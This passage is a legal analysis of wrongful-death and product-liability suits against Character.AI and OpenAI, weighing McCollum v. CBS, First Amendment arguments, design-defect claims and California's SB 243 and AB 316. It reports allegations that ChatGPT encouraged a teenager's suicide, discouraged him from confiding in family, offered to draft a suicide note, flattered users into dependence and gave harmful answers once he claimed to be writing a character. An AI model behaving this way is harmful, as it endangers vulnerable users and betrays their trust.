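Conway declined to accept the company's First Amendment argument on a motion to dismiss, but the company could have raised it again once there was evidence about how the system worked. Some accounts made the ruling sound more final. Courthouse News reported that the company could not use a free-speech defence, and Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, told the outlet that a court had ruled for the first time that "AI chat is not speech". Tech Justice Law, which also represents Garcia, describes the order as rejecting the company's First Amendment argument.

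Conway's 49-page order never cites *McCollum* or any other Osbourne suit. *McCollum*'s First Amendment holding concerns when protected speech can lead to damages, so it becomes relevant only after a court has decided that it is dealing with speech. Conway had not decided that, so she neither followed the holding nor rejected it.

### Design claims and the duty of care

The company had more success on product liability, though not enough to end the claim. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, citing *James v. Meow Media* and the appeal ruling in the Dungeons & Dragons case. But other courts had treated apps as products when the complaint concerned how they worked. In a Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect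 in the app rather than from any idea expressed in it.

In her complaint, Garcia objected to content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also alleged that the app itself did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent material, had no reporting mechanism and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

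The line between design and expression is hard to apply. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", which links the conversations to the design but does not separate the two. An age check can work regardless of what a character says, but a character's human mannerisms consist largely of words, such as the complaint's examples "Uhm" and "Heh". A defendant could reasonably argue that a claim about these mannerisms is a claim about expression.

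Conway rejected one of Garcia's negligence theories and accepted another. Florida law can impose a duty to prevent suicide on someone who takes custody of a person, as a hospital does, but Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical control over her son. Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" to others, if they are in a position to control that risk. Conway accepted this theory because Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers before they released the app.

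The order's discussion of duty is further from *McCollum* than its discussion of the First Amendment. Croskey required a very high degree of foreseeability because a duty of care would have burdened art. Conway found a duty without weighing any burden on expression. Florida's test differs from California's, and she had not yet accepted that the chatbot's output was speech.

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer, not at his mother. The other claims survived, including failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and the claims against Google. She also dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the suit, which Garcia had agreed to.

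### A refused appeal and a settlement

A party in a federal case normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. Character Technologies asked Conway to let it appeal at once, under a statute that allows early appeals on disputed legal questions when an answer could shorten the case. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported the request in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

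The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, also supported the appeal. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE argued that early rulings on a new technology tend to become defaults that last for decades, and warned that the order would let plaintiffs obtain damages for ideas that would be protected in a book or a conversation. The brief did not cite *McCollum*, but for the second point it relied on *Zamora*, *Davidson* and *Olivia N.*, the California television case from which Croskey took much of his reasoning about self-censorship.

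According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, Conway refused, holding that the facts needed more development before an appeal court considered whether AI output is protected speech.

The parties then began gathering evidence. Garcia filed a second amended complaint in July 2025, and in August Shazeer renewed his argument that a Florida court had no power over him personally. Garcia told the Senate in September that her lawyers had reviewed further messages her son sent in his last minutes. She said she had not been allowed to see them because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

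No jury heard that evidence. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had brought similar suits in other states. No appeals court ruled on any part of Garcia's case. Conway's order is one trial judge's view, so other judges, including those in her own district, don't have to follow it.

### The OpenAI suits in San Francisco

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to write a suicide note. Epstein Becker Green's *The Dark Side of AI* lists claims for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and quotes the parents' allegation that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

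Seven more suits followed in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and in November 2025 the plaintiffs in those cases asked for a single judge to handle all eight. Five of the eight concern deaths, and in the other three the plaintiffs are suing over psychological harm to themselves. The petition describes ChatGPT as a defective product whose design makes users dependent on it. It lists features such as a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels.

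OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, while the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on February 3, and added four later cases, for a total of twelve. The group is called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Murphy also stayed all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. The stay covered challenges to the complaints, so any demurrer, the step that ended *McCollum*, had to wait.

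Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more San Francisco suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), published late in the year, still describes whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

The November petition cites section 401 of the Penal Code, which bans aiding or encouraging suicide, together with section 192(b), California's involuntary manslaughter law, so at least some of the families probably rely on both. *McCollum* is a serious obstacle to using section 401, because Croskey required a specific intent to bring about the suicide and direct participation in it. A claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly would not meet that standard. Involuntary manslaughter requires no intent to kill, which may explain why the plaintiffs cite it. Massachusetts prosecutors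 used a similar charge against Michelle Carter.

### Where McCollum is binding

*McCollum* was only persuasive precedent in *Garcia*, because a federal judge in Florida follows the US Supreme Court and the Eleventh Circuit on the First Amendment, and Florida's courts on negligence. The Eleventh Circuit's one-word ruling in *Waller* contained no reasoning for Conway to apply.

A published decision of any California Court of Appeal binds every trial court in the state unless another Court of Appeal has disagreed with it. The judge handling the OpenAI cases therefore cannot ignore *McCollum* as Conway did, and must start from Croskey's requirement of very high foreseeability and, if ChatGPT's output is speech, his requirement of incitement. The families can avoid either rule only by showing that their cases differ materially from *McCollum*. They can also cite *Weirum*, the radio contest case,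 which outranks *McCollum* because the California Supreme Court decided it.

*McCollum* would not be binding on appeal. Murphy's order sends appeals to the First Appellate District, *McCollum* came from the Second, and California's appeal courts do not bind one another. This may not help the families much, since the First District also required incitement in *Olivia N.* (1981). Only the California Supreme Court could overrule both decisions, and it has never ruled on the question in a suicide case.

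### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI is also defending *Joshi v. OpenAI*, a suit in a Florida federal court over a death in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* dates the suit to May 10, 2026. The victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

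*McCollum* is again only persuasive there, and other precedents are closer. *Davidson* and *James* also concerned shootings, and both courts held that the defendants could not have foreseen them. The allegation of help with planning is closer to *Rice*, the case about the manual for contract killers, but the publisher in *Rice* had conceded that it intended to assist murderers.

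## Does a chatbot differ from a song in ways the ruling depended on?

Several of Croskey's reasons for protecting Osbourne relied on features of recorded music. Osbourne had made the music years earlier, for nobody in particular, in a form that listeners do not take literally. A chatbot lacks some of these features. How much each difference matters depends on whether the missing feature supported the First Amendment holding or the negligence holding.

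### Replying to one person

Osbourne's records sounded the same to everyone who bought them, whereas ChatGPT writes each reply in response to one user's latest message and may also draw on what that user wrote weeks before. The *First Amended Complaint* from the Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI turned on a memory feature by default in GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It also alleges that the feature stored details of his beliefs and personality, that ChatGPT shaped its answers around them, and that by March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. Exchanges like these are close to the "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners that Croskey found missing in Osbourne's case.

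Defenders of chatbots reply with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California had argued that games were a special case because the player takes part in the violence. Justice Scalia answered that this was "nothing new", because readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since 1969. Calvert similarly argued in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that a user's input influences a chatbot's output but does not stop it from being speech.

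*Brown* establishes that an interactive medium can have full First Amendment protection. But Croskey discussed interaction to explain why the radio station in *Weirum* owed a duty of care and Osbourne did not. *Brown* was a challenge to a statute, not a suit by an injured player, and it did not address that question. The comparison with books is also imperfect, because a choose-your-own-adventure reader picks among pages already written, which cannot respond to what he discloses about his own life.

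FIRE adds that a chatbot's output depends on the user's requests, so the user is partly expressing himself. Adam did ask many of the questions, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT also offered help he had not asked for, including with a suicide note. A listener's participation also does not necessarily excuse the speaker. In *Weirum*, the station was liable even though the teenagers chose to chase the disc jockey's car.

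### What OpenAI could foresee in the Raine case

Croskey required a very high degree of foreseeability, and CBS knew nothing about John McCollum. OpenAI allegedly had a great deal of information about Adam Raine. Its moderation system scores messages by how likely they are to contain harmful material. According to the complaint, the system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, scoring 181 above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, the month he died. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that he was 16.

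OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

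These figures are compatible. A chatbot can refer someone to a hotline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, which is what the family alleges. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but they also help the family on foreseeability, because ChatGPT presumably produced them in response to signs of danger. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter mainly to causation. The complaint itself quotes him saying they began years before, so a jury might conclude he would have died anyway. But harm to someone with a known history of suicidal thoughts is easier to foresee than harm to a stranger.

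OpenAI also blamed "unforeseeable use" and pointed out that its terms prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The prohibition weakens the claim that the use was unforeseeable, because a company that prohibits a use has foreseen that somebody will try it.

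It is harder to say whether OpenAI "knew" what its software recorded. A company is normally taken to know what its employees know, but these figures are automated scores and don't show that an employee read Adam's messages. A court would also have to determine whether the software scored the messages while Adam was alive or only when someone ran them through it later.

A negligence claim does not require actual knowledge, however. It is enough that a reasonable company would have recognised the danger, and a self-harm detector gives a company a means of doing so. Companies could scan for danger and ignore the results if automated records never counted as a warning, but they would be safer not scanning at all if such records always did. The detector was also unreliable, since it allegedly gave the last image Adam uploaded a score of zero for self-harm risk. That makes it harder to say that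 OpenAI knew of the danger that night, but it gives the family an argument that the safeguard was defective.

Adam's scores may matter less to whether OpenAI owed a duty than to whether it breached one. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), the California Supreme Court told judges to assess foreseeability for a general category of conduct, not for one victim. A judge would then ask whether a chatbot that discusses suicide at length with its users foreseeably endangers some of them. The family can cite OpenAI's statement, published on the day they sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Since the statement came after Adam's death, they would still have to show what the company knew or should have known earlier.

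Two other duty factors from *Rowland* look different here. The connection in time is much closer than in *McCollum*, because Adam was exchanging messages with ChatGPT within hours of his death. On moral blame, the Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o before a Google event. They also allege that in May 2024 it dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and told it never to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the second decision. By the family's own account, the new instructions also told ChatGPT not to encourage self-harm and to let users "feel heard and understood", which may be kinder to someone in distress than a flat refusal.

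### Who could have intended the harm?

Incitement requires intent, and Croskey read section 401 of the Penal Code as requiring it too. It is hard to identify anyone in a chatbot case who had that intent. ChatGPT is not a legal person. The people who built it did not know Adam, and the Raines accuse them of wanting users to stay engaged, not of wanting them to die. Croskey held that knowing some listeners might harm themselves was not enough.

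This is a problem for several other families. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' summary of the first eight suits against OpenAI. Four of them, not including the Raines', cite section 401 and rely on negligence per se, a doctrine that treats breaking a safety law as evidence of carelessness. If section 401 requires specific intent, those plaintiffs must prove it even though they are suing for negligence.

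An ordinary negligence claim does not require intent, because a company can neglect a precaution without wishing anyone harm. Intent would matter only if the output is protected speech and incitement is the only relevant exception, as in *McCollum*. Applied strictly, that rule would almost never allow damages for a chatbot's words, however direct, because no human composes the individual replies. Croskey was protecting artists who could have intended harm but did not, and he had no reason to consider a system that cannot intend anything.

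### Direct answers and role-play

Croskey reasoned that no rational person takes lyrics literally. That reasoning does not cover plain-prose answers to practical questions, which ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam. But literal wording alone does not create liability. The publisher in *Winter* won even though its mushroom encyclopedia was entirely literal.

Role-play makes the question less clear, as with the "come home" message in *Garcia*. In *Raine*, ChatGPT allegedly responded to one question with crisis resources at first, but answered it after Adam said he was building a character. OpenAI could argue that novelists need such answers. The family responds that ChatGPT had itself raised the possibility of a fictional purpose and had months of evidence that Adam was asking for himself.

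A more recent suit is closer to *McCollum*. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. He said the words "eudaimonia", a Greek philosophical term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. His case is one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the claim depends on philosophical discussion alone, a court would struggle to award damages without penalising the kind of ideas that Croskey said Osbourne was free to express. Suits over the same product may therefore have different outcomes.

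### Is the output speech at all?

Croskey's incitement requirement matters only if a chatbot's output is speech. TLPC, the Colorado clinic that supported Garcia, argued that it is not speech because it lacks human intent and expressive purpose. A model produces text by applying statistics to its training data. Garcia's lawyer Matthew Bergman took the same view in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), saying that developers set some rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own".

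FIRE answers that developers make expressive choices when they select training material and adjust the model's behaviour. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, compares these choices to a newspaper editor's. He adds that the First Amendment undoubtedly protects Jackson Pollock's paintings, even though Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. The Pollock comparison is only partly convincing, since he saw the finished canvas before he exhibited it and OpenAI does not read ChatGPT's replies before users do. The argument also creates a problem for the companies, because the more firmly they claim the output as their own expression, the harder it becomes to disown a particular reply.

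A court can avoid most of this dispute by considering listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. The foreign governments that sent it had doubtful rights, but the people who wanted to read it still had a claim. Dobson Santiago concludes in *The Listener's First Amendment* that a court should ask whether the text carried meaning for the user rather than whether the machine was a speaker. ChatGPT's replies are plainly speech under that test.

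TLPC also drew an analogy with copyright, which does not protect material that no human created. But copyright rewards authors, whereas the First Amendment also protects audiences. Copyright also excludes bare facts, yet the First Amendment protects people who publish them. FIRE offers a competing analogy with defamation, since people have sued AI companies over false statements by chatbots, and a statement has to be speech to be defamatory.

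The clinic's third premise was that courts need evidence before they decide. This is persuasive if the answer depends on which choices the developers made, but less so if it depends on what users received, because the transcripts already show that.

The consequences also favour treating the output as speech. FIRE warns that the government could otherwise forbid chatbots to criticise officials. TLPC worried that protection would stop courts and legislatures from dealing with the harms, but protection would not rule out all liability. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg that speech can still be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. Even Barthold concedes in a footnote that some families might get around the First Amendment by alleging that a chatbot "affirmatively facilitated" a suicide, though he wants the standard of proof to be high.

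Volokh's objection is mainly about who should judge the output, rather than whether it is speech. He told Bloomberg that emotional manipulation does not set chatbots apart, because most great literature is designed to manipulate emotions. *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide, and he does not think a jury should decide whether that was unreasonable. He also said that creators should not be liable for harmful behaviour by a tiny fraction of their audience. This is Croskey's argument, and it is strong for anything addressed to the public. It is weaker for a reply to one user whose messages have already revealed the danger, because restricting that reply would take nothing away from the rest of the audience.

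### Which defects can a court judge without judging the words?

A design claim is supposed to avoid the problem, and *Garcia* shows that it can survive a motion to dismiss. Many commentators doubt that the distinction will hold. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Dobson Santiago thinks the line is real but fragile. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but a chatbot's alleged defect may be what it tells a lonely teenager.

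Age checks are the easiest to separate. Goldman argued that the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. The following month, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to check ages. Goldman's rule is therefore too broad, although *Paxton* concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see. Age checks may not help the Raines much, because they allege that ChatGPT already had Adam's age.

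Crisis cut-offs are less neutral, because the system has to read a conversation to know when to stop it, and a duty to stop would single out one subject. Still, a jury could decide whether the cut-off worked without deciding whether the opinions about suicide in ChatGPT's responses were acceptable. The Raines' best evidence that a cut-off was practical is that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics. FIRE would object that structural rules can restrict expression too. It cites *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which a federal judge in Illinois compared a similar argument about video games to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers.

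Human mannerisms and flattery are much harder to separate from content. The mannerisms in the Raines' complaint, like those in *Garcia*, consist largely of words. A jury can find a reply too flattering only by reading it and deciding that ChatGPT should have disagreed with the user. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a California federal judge told social media companies that algorithms for showing users "interesting" content are not protected speech. That reasoning may help with a claim that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT for engagement, but a chatbot generates its own text rather than arranging other people's posts as a social media feed does.

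A family could reduce the problem by holding the company to its own standards. The Raines cite OpenAI's published test results, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent in a category for self-harm instructions on single questions but 73.5 percent in longer conversations. A jury could rule on a claim that OpenAI should have tested long conversations before release without deciding what ChatGPT ought to say about suicide, because OpenAI had already decided that. Such a claim also resembles the remark in *Winter* about software that fails to produce the result its makers designed it for. However, a company with lower standards would be harder to sue this way.

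### The burden of safeguards

Croskey feared that a duty of care would make artists write for their most fragile listener. Barthold objects to bills that would impose such a duty on AI services, arguing that where the product is speech, it is "a duty to censor". These fears are reasonable if the only precaution is to make every answer bland. But a songwriter cannot change a record for one listener, whereas a chatbot can respond differently to a user who says he is suicidal and leave other conversations alone. That makes the burden smaller, though a cautious system will still sometimes interrupt a novelist writing about suicide or end a conversation that was helping someone.

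California has since required some of these precautions by statute. *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The definition depends on what a system can do, so it may well include ChatGPT. The law exempts a video game character only if the character is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm.

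An operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

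The governor signed SB 243 six months after Adam's death, so it does not set the standard for what OpenAI should have done then. It may still influence how a court weighs the burden of safeguards, because the legislature has decided that a suicide protocol is reasonable to require. OpenAI's 100 referrals would satisfy only part of that requirement, since the protocol must also aim to prevent harmful content. The law has no provision protecting compliant companies from other claims, and it expressly preserves duties under other laws, which leaves both negligence suits and *McCollum* in place. Because the protocol governs what a chatbot may say, SB 243 could face a First Amendment challenge.

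A second law, AB 316, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a case governed by the section, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying, as Bergman did, that the chatbot was on its own. Defendants can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The section does not treat a chatbot's output as something a person intended, so it does not help a family prove incitement or a violation of section 401.
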